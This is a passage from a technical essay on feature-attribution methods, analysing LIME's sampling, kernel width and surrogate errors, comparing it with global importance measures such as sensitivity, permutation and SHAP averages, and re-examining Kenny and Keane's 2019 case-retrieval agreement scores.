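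The same property affected Patel's experiment, which tested how LIME explanations of an income model change when the model receives ages grouped into bands. Patel had to turn off LIME's default ranges, which would have grouped the ages in the ungrouped condition too and left the comparison without a proper control.

### The surrogate's error at the query

A local surrogate generally doesn't match the model even at the query itself, even with unlimited samples and a linear model. At the query, where every feature is on, the surrogate's output for a linear model is the model's output at the means of the query's ranges. In the example, that is 3 × 0 + 8 = 8 with five ranges and 3 × 2.5 + 7.5 = 15 with four, while the model's actual output is 12.

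More samples do not help, because the error comes from using ranges. All queries that share the same ranges get the same surrogate output, but the model's output varies among them, so the surrogate can match the model at only some of these queries. Garreau and von Luxburg had found the same in their simplified version, where the error at the query converges to a nonzero value unless several terms cancel. They regard the size of the error as a hint about how far to trust the explanation. Error also has other sources. With ranges turned off, Burger still measured an average gap of 0.089 between the surrogate's output at the query and an income model's probability.

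This error does not by itself make the coefficients wrong. With 25 ranges, the surrogate in the example would output 3 × 0.8 + 8.8 = 11.2, which is closer to 12, and its coefficients would also be closer to the contributions. But a surrogate with ranges off would match this linear model almost perfectly, and its coefficients would be further from the contributions than those of any version in the table.

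### Models with branches

The kernel width matters when the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, as in the four-sample house example. Garreau and von Luxburg fitted a nonlinear regression to wine data and ran LIME on one prediction 100 times at each of many widths. The coefficient of one of the four features they plotted changed sign as the width grew. They find this worrying because a user would report a positive influence at one width and a negative influence at another.

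They also state that every coefficient approaches zero as the width approaches zero. This cannot be right for the limit itself, because their formula for linear models does not contain the width. The zeros in their plots more likely come from the ridge penalty, which outweighs the fit at very small widths.

They advise choosing a large width and consider the default satisfactory. A large width makes the coefficients steadier but much less local than they were meant to be. At a very large width, all samples count equally, and a feature's coefficient depends only on which range the query's value for that feature falls in. With four ranges, each feature has only four possible coefficients, so a small table computed once could replace every LIME explanation of the model. The default width is smaller but still large enough for distant parts of the data to affect the result.

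Decision trees show the effect clearly. A tree splits the inputs into rectangular regions and returns one number in each. Suppose it returns 1 for houses in the top quarter for both floor area and bathrooms, and 0 for all others. At the default width for two columns, a house in the top quarter for both gets a coefficient of 0.34 for each feature, which is reasonable. For a house in the top quarter for area but the bottom quarter for bathrooms, the tree would return 0 whatever the area, because the house has too few bathrooms. LIME still gives area a coefficient of 0.22, because some large houses among the perturbed samples have many bathrooms and get a 1, while smaller houses always get a 0. The coefficient reflects a pattern across all houses that doesn't apply to this house.

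Garreau and von Luxburg call such results artefacts. They fitted a tree to a function with a single bump and found that LIME still gave a feature a high coefficient for queries far from the bump, where the function was flat, if the query's value for that feature fell within the bump's range. They expect the problem to fade with many features, because a query's values then rarely fall within a region's range on most of them. They suggest that a distance based on the actual values might also reduce the problem.

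In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) make a related criticism using a model with two branches. If x₆ is at most 0, the output is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and otherwise it is a₃x₃ + a₄x₄. For a query with x₆ below 0, the model does not use x₃ or x₄, yet LIME gives them nonzero coefficients. The guarantee that unused features get zero coefficients covers only features the model never uses, and the model uses x₃ and x₄ on the other branch.

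The limit formula gives the size of the effect. Assume six independent features and a median of 0 for x₆. At the default width, samples on the query's own branch carry 52% of the total proximity weight, and the other branch's samples carry 48%. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are therefore 52% of what they would be if the first branch applied everywhere, and those of x₃ and x₄ are 48% of what they would be if the second did. If a₁ and a₃ are equal and the query has the same value for x₁ and x₃, LIME ranks x₁, which the model uses for this query, only slightly above x₃, which it does not use. For such a model, default LIME nearly averages the two branches, as a global method would.

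### Text and images

Text and images have no ranges, and the results for them are more favourable. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* studies models that receive a TF-IDF score for each word, which is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection as a whole. For a linear model, the coefficient of a word is approximately

1.36 × the model's weight for the word × the word's TF-IDF score

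The coefficient LIME returns for a word is that word's contribution, scaled by a constant. LIME turns a word off by deleting it, which reduces its score to zero, so zero is the natural baseline for the contribution. The constant exceeds 1 because the scores in a document are rescaled to a fixed overall length, so deleting some words raises the scores of the rest. The derivation assumes a very large kernel width and many words of similar importance, but its predictions matched 100 runs at the default settings on a text with 29 distinct words.

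LIME also explains small decision trees better on text than on tables. One test model returned 1 for a restaurant review if it contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words large coefficients, with the largest for "food", and gave the review's other words coefficients near zero. Perturbed samples of a text contain only words from that text, so the model never takes a branch that requires any other word. Kernel width is still a problem, however. In another example, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive at widths above 0.2, including the default.

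For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* derives an exact result for linear models. The coefficient of a superpixel is

Σ weight × (pixel value − replacement value)

summed over the pixels in the superpixel. This too is a contribution, measured from the colour that LIME uses to fill masked regions, and it does not depend on the kernel width. So a superpixel that barely differs from its fill, like the blue sky described earlier, gets a coefficient near zero.

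The analysis also covers a model that detects a shape, returning 1 if every pixel of the shape is bright and 0 otherwise. With a black fill and a shape that lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape extends over several superpixels, LIME still identifies the right ones but gives them smaller coefficients. At large kernel widths, each of k superpixels gets about 1/2^(k−1), or 1/8 for four superpixels, because switching one on changes the output only if the other k − 1 are already on, and each is on half the time. Each additional superpixel halves the coefficients even if it contains only a sliver of the shape, so the size of a coefficient depends partly on where the superpixel boundaries fall.

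The linear formula partly predicts LIME's explanations of real image classifiers, even though those classifiers are not linear. Replacing each weight with a neural network's average slope along a straight path from the filled image to the original lets the formula apply to that network. The result, summed over a superpixel, equals another kind of explanation called integrated gradients. The researchers compared the top five superpixels under this approximation with LIME's top five on 1,000 images per network. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for Inception V3, which has 159 layers. Chance would give about 0.05.

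## Computing one set of weights for the whole model

Researchers can compute global weights by changing a feature throughout the data and averaging the effect, reading the weights inside a neural network, fitting a single surrogate to all the model's outputs, or averaging many local explanations. The best-known comparison with LIME, *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019), used three global methods called sensitivity, perturbation and connection weights.

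### Zeroing or shifting a feature

Sensitivity is the average change in the output when a feature drops to zero:

sensitivity of feature i = (1/n) × Σ |f(x) − f(x with feature i at zero)|

The sum runs over the n rows of the training data. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, with both features uniform between −10 and 10, setting x₁ to zero changes the output by |3x₁|, and setting x₂ to zero changes it by |x₂|. Both |x₁| and |x₂| average 5, so the sensitivity is 15 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. For the single query x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 9, by contrast, the contributions are 3 and 9, and default LIME returns 10 and 10.

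The main weakness is that the result depends on where each feature's zero lies. Suppose someone records x₂ on a scale from 90 to 110 and adjusts the model to keep its outputs the same. The sensitivity of x₂ rises from 5 to 100, far above that of x₁. Zero is a natural choice for a yes/no feature, but no house has a floor area of zero. Shifting each column so that its average is zero avoids the worst cases.

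Perturbation shifts a feature up and down by a fixed percentage and adds the two changes:

perturbation weight of feature i = (1/n) × Σ (|f(x, i raised) − f(x)| + |f(x, i lowered) − f(x)|)

Kenny and Keane used 20%, which earlier work had suggested as the best range. If the shift is 20% of the feature's own value, the weights in the example are 6 and 2, or 0.4 times the sensitivities. The factor is the same for every linear model, so the two methods can rank features differently only when the model is nonlinear.

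Small shifts can miss a threshold. Suppose a decision tree splits only on whether a house has more than 1.5 bathrooms. A 20% shift changes two bathrooms to 1.6 or 2.4 and one bathroom to 0.8 or 1.2. No house crosses the threshold, so the feature gets a weight of zero even though it is the only one the tree uses. Sensitivity does detect the feature's effect, because zero and two bathrooms are on opposite sides of the threshold.

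### Multiplying the weights inside a network

Connection weights need no data at all, but they require access to the inside of the model. A simple neural network passes its inputs to a layer of hidden neurons, which pass their results to the output. Each connection has a weight, and the method multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths:

connection weight of feature i = Σ (weight from input i to neuron k) × (weight from neuron k to the output)

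The sum runs over all hidden neurons k. According to R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights*, the method also works with several hidden layers, but its values are comparable only within one model. Paths with opposite signs cancel, which is listed in the documentation as an advantage over Garson's algorithm, an older method that uses absolute values. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested several methods on simulated data with known relationships, and connection weights did best.

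Cancelling can also hide a real effect. Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons that computes

f = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 2x − 4)

The products along the two paths are 2 × 1 and 2 × (−1), which sum to a connection weight of zero. Yet the output rises from 0 to 4 as x goes from 0 to 2. The method does not account for where each neuron switches on, so it gives the slope the network would have if every neuron were always on.

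Kenny and Keane did not apply connection weights to networks with more than two output classes, because the method was not designed for those networks' output layers. They also took the absolute value of every global weight before measuring distances, which discards the sign that the method preserves.

### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance is the method Fisher, Rudin and Dominici used to measure reliance, but many users subtract the errors before and after shuffling instead of dividing them:

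permutation importance of feature i = error with column i shuffled − original error

In the example, mean squared error rises by 600 for x₁ and 67 for x₂, provided the model's errors are unrelated to the features. Squaring turns a ratio of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1.

Because this calculation uses the true outcomes, it measures how much a feature contributes to the model's accuracy. Suppose a model adds a column of random noise to its predictions. Shuffling that column replaces one set of random errors with another, so the column's importance is about zero even though the model uses it. Comparing the model's outputs after shuffling with its original outputs, instead of with the true outcomes, would show that the model uses the column.

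Like LIME's default sampling for tables, shuffling creates combinations of values that the data do not contain. An alternative is to train a second model without the feature and measure how much accuracy falls, an approach Amoukou and Brunel build on. This avoids unrealistic rows but does not measure how much the original model relies on the feature. If the number of rooms can replace floor area as a predictor, the second model is nearly as accurate, and area gets almost no importance even if the original model relies on it entirely.

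SAGE, a method based on Shapley values, measures the model's loss with different groups of features available and scores each feature by its share of the improvement. Sarpong and Commey warn against using such scores to choose features for a new model, citing counterexamples in which the features with the best scores do not form the best set.

### Fitting one linear surrogate

A global linear surrogate is an ordinary regression with the model's outputs in place of the true outcomes. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, rescale the outputs and the features to a standard deviation of 1, which makes the coefficients comparable, and fit

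model output ≈ α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

They recommend publishing two checks with the coefficients. The first is fidelity, measured as the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The second is stability, which they measure by refitting the surrogate on random resamples of the rows and checking how far the coefficients move.

A straight line cannot represent an effect that rises in both directions from a midpoint. If f = x₁² + x₂, with the same uniform features, the surrogate gives x₁ a coefficient of zero, although x₁ accounts for 96% of the variation in the output. The fidelity of 4% would warn a user that the coefficients describe this model poorly. Kim and colleagues prove that such a feature can rank first by average SHAP value and still have a coefficient of zero, so they report importance and direction separately. Correlated features, such as the rooms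 and floor areas discussed earlier, remain a problem even when fidelity is perfect.

The table gives each method's result for f = 3x₁ + x₂ and how much computation it needs for a larger model with 20 features and 10,000 rows of data.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 15 | 5 | 210,000 |
| Perturbation by 20% | 6 | 2 | 410,000 |
| Connection weights | 3 | 1 | none |
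| Permutation, rise in squared error | 600 | 67 | 210,000 |
| Global linear surrogate, rescaled | 0.95 | 0.32 | 10,000 |
| Average absolute LIME coefficient | 20 | 6.7 | 50 million |

The last row of the table assumes default LIME explanations of all 10,000 data rows, with 5,000 samples each. A user could explain only 42 queries with the computation needed for one sensitivity calculation.

### Averaging local explanations

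The usual way to turn local weights into global ones is to average their absolute values. For SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values for each prediction, the formula is

importance of feature j = (1/m) × Σ |SHAP value of feature j for query i|

where the sum runs over m queries. Without the absolute values, both features in the example would average zero, because their positive and negative contributions cancel.

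Ribeiro and colleagues used a different score for text:

I_j = √( Σ |W_ij| )

Here W_ij is the local weight of word j in document i. The score I is meant for choosing a few explanations to show a user. The procedure, called submodular pick, explains every document, computes I for every word, and then repeatedly adds the document whose explanation contains the uncovered words with the highest total I. Finding the best possible selection would take too long, but this method always reaches at least 63% of the best coverage.

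The score is flawed as a global weight because it adds up a word's weights without dividing by the number of documents that contain the word. If "the" has a weight of 0.01 in each of 900 reviews, it scores √9 = 3, while "awful", with a weight of 0.4 in each of ten reviews, scores only √4 = 2. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested whether this matters by deleting words from each document in order of global importance and measuring the fall in the probability of the predicted class. On 3,000 short reviews and on newsgroup posts from 20 categories, deleting words by LIME's score lowered the probability only slightly more than deleting them at random, and the first few deletions lowered it no more than random ones.

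Dividing by the number of documents in which a word has a nonzero weight worked much better, giving "awful" a score of 0.4 and "the" a score of 0.01. But a plain average penalizes a word that matters for one category and appears in others with little effect. Van der Linden and colleagues tried multiplying LIME's score by a factor that is near 1 if a word's weights concentrate in one category and near 0 if they spread over many. This worked better than the plain average on the newsgroup posts but slightly worse on the reviews, which have only two classes. *NormLime* (2019) instead uses a weighted average, in which an explanation counts for more if the feature is prominent in it.

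An average can also hide a feature that has a large effect on only a few predictions. A feature that contributes 10 to one prediction in a hundred, and nothing to the rest, averages 0.1 and ranks below a feature that contributes 0.2 to every prediction. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers and found that all of them used such averages, although some knew that these could hide rare but influential features. The researchers propose adding other summaries, such as the range between a feature's highest and lowest local weights. In a further study with seven developers, seeing several summaries made participants less certain that they understood the model, and their doubt was probably justified.

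A model can depend on a feature even when the feature's average SHAP value is exactly zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function on a ring-shaped set of data that clearly depends on both its inputs, yet the first input's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. SHAP mixes values from different rows, so it also runs the model on points off the ring, and the paper chooses the function's outputs there to cancel the first input's effect.

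The remedy is to shuffle every column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. A small average then provably means that dropping the feature would change the outputs little. This holds even for KernelSHAP, the most common approximation, however inaccurate it is. Effects in a real model are unlikely to cancel as neatly as in the constructed one, but shuffling adds almost no computation. The guarantee covers only SHAP and the decision to discard a feature, so it does not establish that the remaining features are ranked correctly.

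### When one set of weights is enough

A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so local fitting can add noise but no information. With 5,000 samples, default LIME's two coefficients of 10 in the example would vary between runs with standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.5, so which one was larger would be a matter of chance. Turning the ranges off removes nearly all of this noise, but then LIME only recovers, one query at a time, slopes that a single regression would have found.

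Feature contributions in a linear model differ between queries, but computing them requires only the global weights and the query's values. A comparison of global and local weights should therefore check whether those values were available alongside the global weights.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares local SHAP values with their global averages for features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from inside a neural network. Most of these features are inactive for any given input. For 100 sentences, the researchers removed features and checked whether the effects matched the local values or the averages. Local values were much better at identifying important features, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only features active in the sentence, so it had come from separating active features from inactive ones.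 Local values remained better at predicting the direction of each effect, which averaging absolute values erases.

One set of weights fails when a feature's effect depends on another feature. Suppose a model returns x₁ when a switch is on and x₂ when it is off. The switch is on half the time, and x₁ and x₂ are both uniform between −10 and 10. x₁ and x₂ each have a sensitivity of 2.5, half of what it would be if the model always used that feature. A global linear surrogate gives each a slope of 0.5. The true slopes of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 when the switch is on, and 0 and 1 when it is off, so the global slopes are wrong for every query.

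The problem is partly visible in the global numbers. The surrogate's fidelity is only 50%, and the switch has a sensitivity of 3.3, the highest of the three. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a more direct check called heterogeneity, which measures how much a feature's effect differs between rows. In the switch model, raising x₁ from 0 to 5 adds 5 to the output in half the rows and nothing in the others, so the mean effect and the standard deviation are both 2.5. In the linear model, the same change adds 15 in every row, so the standard deviation is zero. Even when heterogeneity is low, one slope may not be enough. The earlier model that adds less per square metre beyond 100 square metres may have no heterogeneity in this sense, but it needs a curve.

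Two sets of weights would describe the switch model exactly, one for each group of rows. Amoukou and Brunel look for such groups automatically. They measure how much worse each row's prediction gets when they leave out each feature, group rows with similar results, and compute one set of importances per group. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) reduces many local surrogates to a small set that can replace the rest.

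### Averaging against noise

The choice between global and local weights is a trade-off. A global weight averages away real differences between inputs, while a local weight rests on fewer relevant samples. Let V be the variance of a feature's true local weight across queries. A global weight equal to the average has a mean squared error of V. A local estimate has an error of

b² + s²

where b is the bias from samples on which the model behaves differently than at the query, and s is the standard deviation between runs. Local weights are more accurate on average only if b² + s² is less than V. In a linear model V is zero, so they cannot win.

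In the switch model, the slope of x₁ is 1 or 0, so V is 0.25. Default LIME mixes the two cases, as it did with the two-branch model. At its kernel width for three columns, about 1.30, it gives x₁ 57% of the correct coefficient when the switch is on, and 43% of that same coefficient when x₁ should get zero. On this scale b is 0.43 and b² is 0.18, so even before counting noise, default LIME is only modestly better than a global weight.

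Drawing more samples reduces s but not b. A kernel width of 0.5 would cut b to 0.12, but the 5,000 samples would then carry as much information as about 700 equally weighted ones, compared with 4,700 at the default width. The noise would be roughly 2.6 times as large, and a user would need nearly seven times as many samples to return it to its level at the default width.

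## Comparing LIME with global weights by retrieving similar cases

The 2019 comparison of LIME with global weights grew out of research on explaining neural networks by showing similar cases. Researchers in that field were already comparing global with local weights more than a decade before LIME, because the weights determine which cases the user sees.

### Weights for a case search

In 2000, Shin, Yun and colleagues trained neural networks on several datasets, computed one set of global weights from each network, and used the weights to search the training data for cases similar to the query. They compared four kinds of weights, called sensitivity, activity, saliency and relevance. According to Phetkaew's review of the paper, also titled *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory-Based Learning to Data Mining*, activity depends on how much each hidden neuron's activation level varies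 over the training data, while saliency and relevance depend on the network's connection weights. Keane and Kenny report in their survey that sensitivity and activity seemed to work best, although the conclusions differed between datasets.

Shin and colleagues also used the two systems to check each other. Under the rule in Phetkaew's slides, the program refuses to answer if the network and the retrieved cases give different classes, and the rejection ratio is the share of queries it refuses. That ratio is one minus the agreement score that Kenny and Keane later used to judge weights. As the number of irrelevant features grew, the error rate stayed low but the rejection ratio rose moderately. The weights presumably only partly suppressed the irrelevant features.

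These weights are the same for every query. In *A local weighting method to the integration of neural network and case based reasoning*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2001) proposed weights specific to each case and tried them on an artificial dataset built from a sine curve. By 2004 the group had tested such weights on four datasets, with the favourable results mentioned earlier. However, its network produced weights instead of predictions.

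### Local linear models before LIME

*A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) describes a way to get local weights from an existing predictive model. The system creates artificial cases by changing one feature of the query at a time, either adding noise to a number or replacing one category with another. It runs the model on each artificial case and fits a linear formula to the outputs, counting cases closer to the query more heavily. The absolute value of each coefficient then becomes that feature's weight in a nearest-neighbour search of the training data.

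They tried this on a network that predicts blood alcohol from a person's weight, gender, meal, drinking time and units drunk. For a man of 79 kilograms who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted a level of 26. The program retrieved the case of a man of 70 kilograms who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. It listed units drunk and drinking time as the most important features, and used the linear formula to explain that the second man's level was lower because he drank less over a longer time.

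Another query was a man who had drunk no alcohol. The program correctly found that amount was the only important feature, since his body weight could not affect his alcohol level. A global weight would not show this, because body weight matters for everyone who drinks.

Nugent and Cunningham judged by inspection that these explanations were convincing, but reported no scores comparing local with global weights. Their examples show that local weights can capture something real, but not how often they do. A sequel, *Gaining insight through case-based explanation* (Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham, 2009), used local logistic regression. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) reports that people in Nugent and colleagues' user tests were more satisfied with the system when it showed them cases. However, people can be satisfied with a case even when the wrong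 weights were used to retrieve it.

The method closely resembles LIME, but its coefficients are more local. Each artificial case differs from the query in a single feature, so each coefficient is close to the model's slope along that feature at the query. Default LIME's coefficients for tabular data are instead differences between averages over a much wider range of cases.

### The 2019 experiment

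*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* brought the old methods and LIME into one test. Kenny and Keane trained a neural network with one hidden layer on each of seven public datasets. They then extracted feature weights by seven methods, ran a nearest-neighbour classifier with each set of weights, and calculated

agreement = (test inputs on which classifier and network predict the same class) / (all test inputs)

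A score of 1 means that the classifier and the network always agree. The score does not depend on the true classes of the test inputs, so when the classifier reproduces one of the network's mistakes, that counts as agreement.

They chose datasets with many features, on which an unweighted search predicted relatively poorly and the network predicted better. Before the search, they removed every training case that the network misclassified. The stored class of each remaining case therefore matches the network's prediction for it, so any disagreement with the network on a test input comes from retrieving the wrong cases.

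The drawback of removing misclassified cases is that they often lie near the boundary between two classes, where the weights make the most difference. Relabelling them with the network's predictions would have kept them in the search. Kenny and Keane also ran the experiment with these cases left in under their original labels. Agreement fell overall, but the order of the methods did not change appreciably, so removing them probably did not determine the result.

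Three of the four methods are global: sensitivity, perturbation and connection weights. The fourth is LIME, which the paper labels "local linear model" because Kenny and Keane wanted to represent Nugent and Cunningham's method, although they used LIME's public code. For all four methods, the search multiplies the difference between the query and a stored case on each feature by a weight.

The remaining three methods use an approach that Kenny and Keane call COLE, for contributions oriented local explanations. It replaces every case, stored or new, with a list of its features' contributions to the network's output, then runs an unweighted search on those lists. Each method calculates the contributions with a different existing technique: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. All three techniques work backwards through the network from the output to the inputs,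 and need access to the network's internals.

The table gives the agreement scores. Connect-4, Thyroid and Nursery have more than two classes, and the other datasets have two. The number of neighbours, k, varied from 1 to 10.

| Dataset | Features | k | Unweighted | LIME | Sensitivity | Perturbation | Connection weights | LRP | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
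| Connect-4 | 126 | 5 | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.849 | 0.861 | – | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid | 21 | 5 | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.974 | – | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Nursery | 27 | 1 | 0.790 | 0.878 | 0.966 | 0.943 | – | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adult census | 16 | 1 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Credit default | 24 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
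| Bank marketing | 127 | 10 | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2 | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.877 | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.965 | 0.983 |
| Mean | | | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.990 |

LIME has the lowest mean of the seven weighting methods, though it improves on an unweighted search. Kenny and Keane found comparable results on five regression datasets but did not publish those scores.

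### How far behind LIME was

The paper does not include the counts and partial averages below, but they can be calculated from the table. LIME scores higher than perturbation on one of the seven datasets. It scores higher than sensitivity on two and ties with it on one. Neither result is strong evidence of a real difference. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win on at least six of the seven datasets in an eighth of such comparisons.

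The mean for connection weights, the highest of any global method in the table, is misleading because it covers only the four two-class datasets, which were easier for most methods. On those four, LIME averages 0.960 and connection weights 0.954, with LIME ahead on three and tied on the other.

| Datasets | Unweighted | LIME | Sensitivity | Perturbation | Connection weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
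| Four with two classes | 0.947 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.966 | 0.954 |
| Three with more classes | 0.863 | 0.898 | 0.933 | 0.926 | – |
| All except Nursery | 0.932 | 0.943 | 0.940 | 0.950 | – |

Most of LIME's deficit comes from the datasets with more than two classes, and most of that from Nursery. Without Nursery, LIME would be ahead of sensitivity.

The cause may be how LIME samples the data rather than the number of classes. Nursery records applications to nursery schools as answers to eight questions, each with two to five possible answers. The network receives one yes/no column per answer, 27 in total. LIME draws each column independently, so a perturbed sample can describe a family that has both one child and three children, or give no answer about children at all. Every combination of answers occurs exactly once in Nursery's data, so we can calculate that independent columns produce a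 valid application about 0.14% of the time, or in 7 of 5,000 samples. If Kenny and Keane ran LIME directly on the 27 columns, nearly all of what it learned came from the network's outputs for invalid applications. Sensitivity changes one column at a time, so it alters at most one answer per row.

Connect-4, a board game, has the same structure, with 42 squares and three possible states for each. Bank marketing has two classes, but it also splits categories, which gives it 127 columns, and LIME trails sensitivity there by 0.030. On the other four datasets, LIME averages 0.972, compared with 0.957 for sensitivity and 0.975 for perturbation. This is consistent with the idea that split categories caused the trouble, but with only seven datasets, many other explanations formed after seeing the scores could also fit.

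LIME's settings, rather than the method itself, may explain its deficit. By default, LIME's code keeps only ten features, so a search of Connect-4 would ignore 116 of the 126 columns, while the global methods would use them all. Very wide default neighbourhoods could also have contributed. The paper does not give the LIME settings, so a reader cannot tell how much of the deficit comes from the method and how much from the settings.

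### Missing error bars

Each score comes from a single split of the data into training and test cases. Kenny and Keane did not cross-validate, which would have repeated the experiment on different splits, because they were interested only in how well one system maps onto the other. They set aside 10% to 33% of each dataset for testing and chose the splits to challenge the unweighted search. They also chose values of k that worked well across all the weighting methods.

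The breast-cancer scores show why repetition matters. The standard dataset has 569 patients, and a tenth of that is 57. Nearly all the published scores equal a whole number divided by 57. LIME's 0.930, for example, is 53 agreements out of 57, perturbation's 0.947 is 54, and sensitivity's 0.877 is 50. One patient therefore changes a score by 0.018, which is more than the difference between LIME's and perturbation's means over all seven datasets. LIME's clearest win over sensitivity is its lead of three patients on this dataset.

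The larger datasets do not have this problem. Even a tenth of Nursery is about 1,300 cases, which puts the standard error of each score below 0.01, and LIME trails perturbation by 0.065 and sensitivity by 0.088. Chance in selecting test cases cannot plausibly explain gaps that large. But this standard error covers only the selection of test cases. Retraining the network from a different random start could change both its behaviour and the weights, and LIME's random sampling could change its coefficients. The published scores do not measure either effect.

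### How both conclusions came from one table

Kenny and Keane concluded from their experiment that local methods do better on average than global ones. In a survey they wrote the same year, they said that LIME was not appreciably better than popular global methods. Since the survey cites the experiment, the second statement is a reading of the same scores, not a second finding.

The table supports both statements. The four local methods have an average score of 0.972, and the three global ones 0.949. That advantage comes entirely from the three contribution-based methods, because LIME, the other local method, has a lower mean than every global method. The survey's wording overstates LIME's performance a little, since LIME was on average slightly worse than sensitivity and perturbation.

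The experiment therefore does not support the view that weights are better simply because they are local. It also only weakly supports the view that global weights describe a network better than LIME's do, because the agreement score depends on how the search uses the weights as well as on the weights themselves.

### Local weights in a distance formula

LIME's weights describe the model around the query, but the search uses them to measure the distance to every stored case, including cases where the model behaves differently. For example, the model from the previous section returns x₁ when a switch is on and x₂ when it is off. Suppose the class depends on whether the output is positive. For a query with the switch on and x₁ = 5, the exact local slopes are 1 for x₁ and 0 for both x₂ and the switch. A search with those weights finds cases with x₁ close to 5 and ignores the other features.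 Half of these cases have the switch off, so their class depends on x₂, which could be anything. As a result, the retrieved case has the right class only 75% of the time.

Sensitivity gives all three features substantial weights, which describe this query incorrectly. But with a thousand stored cases, a search using these weights nearly always finds one that matches the query on the switch and is close to it on x₁ and x₂, and that case nearly always has the right class. Global weights can therefore score higher on agreement than perfectly faithful local slopes. Nothing suggests that this happened on all seven datasets, but we can't rule it out from the score.

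Another difficulty with default LIME is that its coefficients are closer to contributions than to slopes. In the earlier example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ with the query x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 9, both coefficients were 10. Suppose the model classifies a case as "yes" when its output is above 7. The query's output is 12, so it is a "yes". The search compares the query with two stored cases, multiplying squared differences by the weights.

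| Stored case | Output | Class | Squared distance, LIME weights (10, 10) | Squared distance, sensitivity weights (15, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 6 | 9 | yes | 90 | 45 |
| x₁ = −1, x₂ = 9 | 6 | no | 40 | 60 |

The search retrieves the second case and gets the class wrong when it uses LIME's weights, but retrieves the first case and gets the class right when it uses sensitivity's weights. A distance formula needs weights that reflect how fast the output changes, and default LIME's coefficients do not. Nugent and Cunningham's coefficients are close to slopes and would suit the formula better. LIME's code was therefore a poor substitute for their method, and the LIME column shouldn't be used to judge that method.

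The search also discards the signs of the weights, since a negative weight would make a case seem closer the more it differed. This loses little information when a feature always works in the same direction, because high and low values are already far apart. It loses more when the same value raises the output for one case and lowers it for another, because the two cases look identical on that feature whatever its absolute weight.

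The search depends on the ratios between weights, so a correct ranking doesn't guarantee a good score. For example, sensitivity and permutation importance rank these two features in the same order but give ratios of 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) also evaluates feature weights by using them in a nearest-neighbour predictor. It combines several explanation methods, which can include LIME, after converting each method's scores to ranks. This makes methods with different scales comparable but discards the ratios.

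### Why contributions did best

The contribution-based methods avoid the mismatch because they compare contributions with contributions. In the example, the query's contributions are 3 and 9, the first stored case's are 3 and 6, and the second's are −3 and 9. The squared distances from the query are 9 and 36, so the search correctly retrieves the first case. These methods also keep the signs of the contributions, and they describe each stored case by how the network treats that case rather than how it treats the query.

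In a linear model, though, none of this requires anything local. The difference between two contributions of the same feature is its weight times the difference in values, and squaring gives

(w × x − w × q)² = w² × (x − q)²

where x is the stored case's value and q the query's. A search on contributions is then the same as a search with global weights, except that the weights are squared. Running the global methods with squared weights would have shown how much of COLE's lead on real networks comes from this. It would have cost almost nothing.

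There is a more serious reservation about the near-perfect scores. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide up the network's output, so a case's contributions add up to that output minus a fixed starting value. With n features, it follows that

difference between two outputs ≤ √n × distance between the two lists of contributions

Two cases with nearly identical contributions must therefore have nearly identical outputs, and usually the same predicted class, so high agreement is partly built in. If we described each case only by the network's output and retrieved the case with the closest output, agreement for two classes would be almost perfect, even though the description contains no information about features.

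For networks with more than two classes, the leak is more direct. Kenny and Keane's procedure calculates contributions to the class that the network predicts for each case. Two cases that share a feature value can then get similar contributions if the network puts them in the same class, and quite different ones if it doesn't. This may be why DeepLIFT and integrated gradients score 1.000 on all three of these datasets. Kenny and Keane suggest instead that the extra connection weights in the output layers of such networks help to separate the classes. The two explanations overlap, since the predicted class affects the contributions through those weights.

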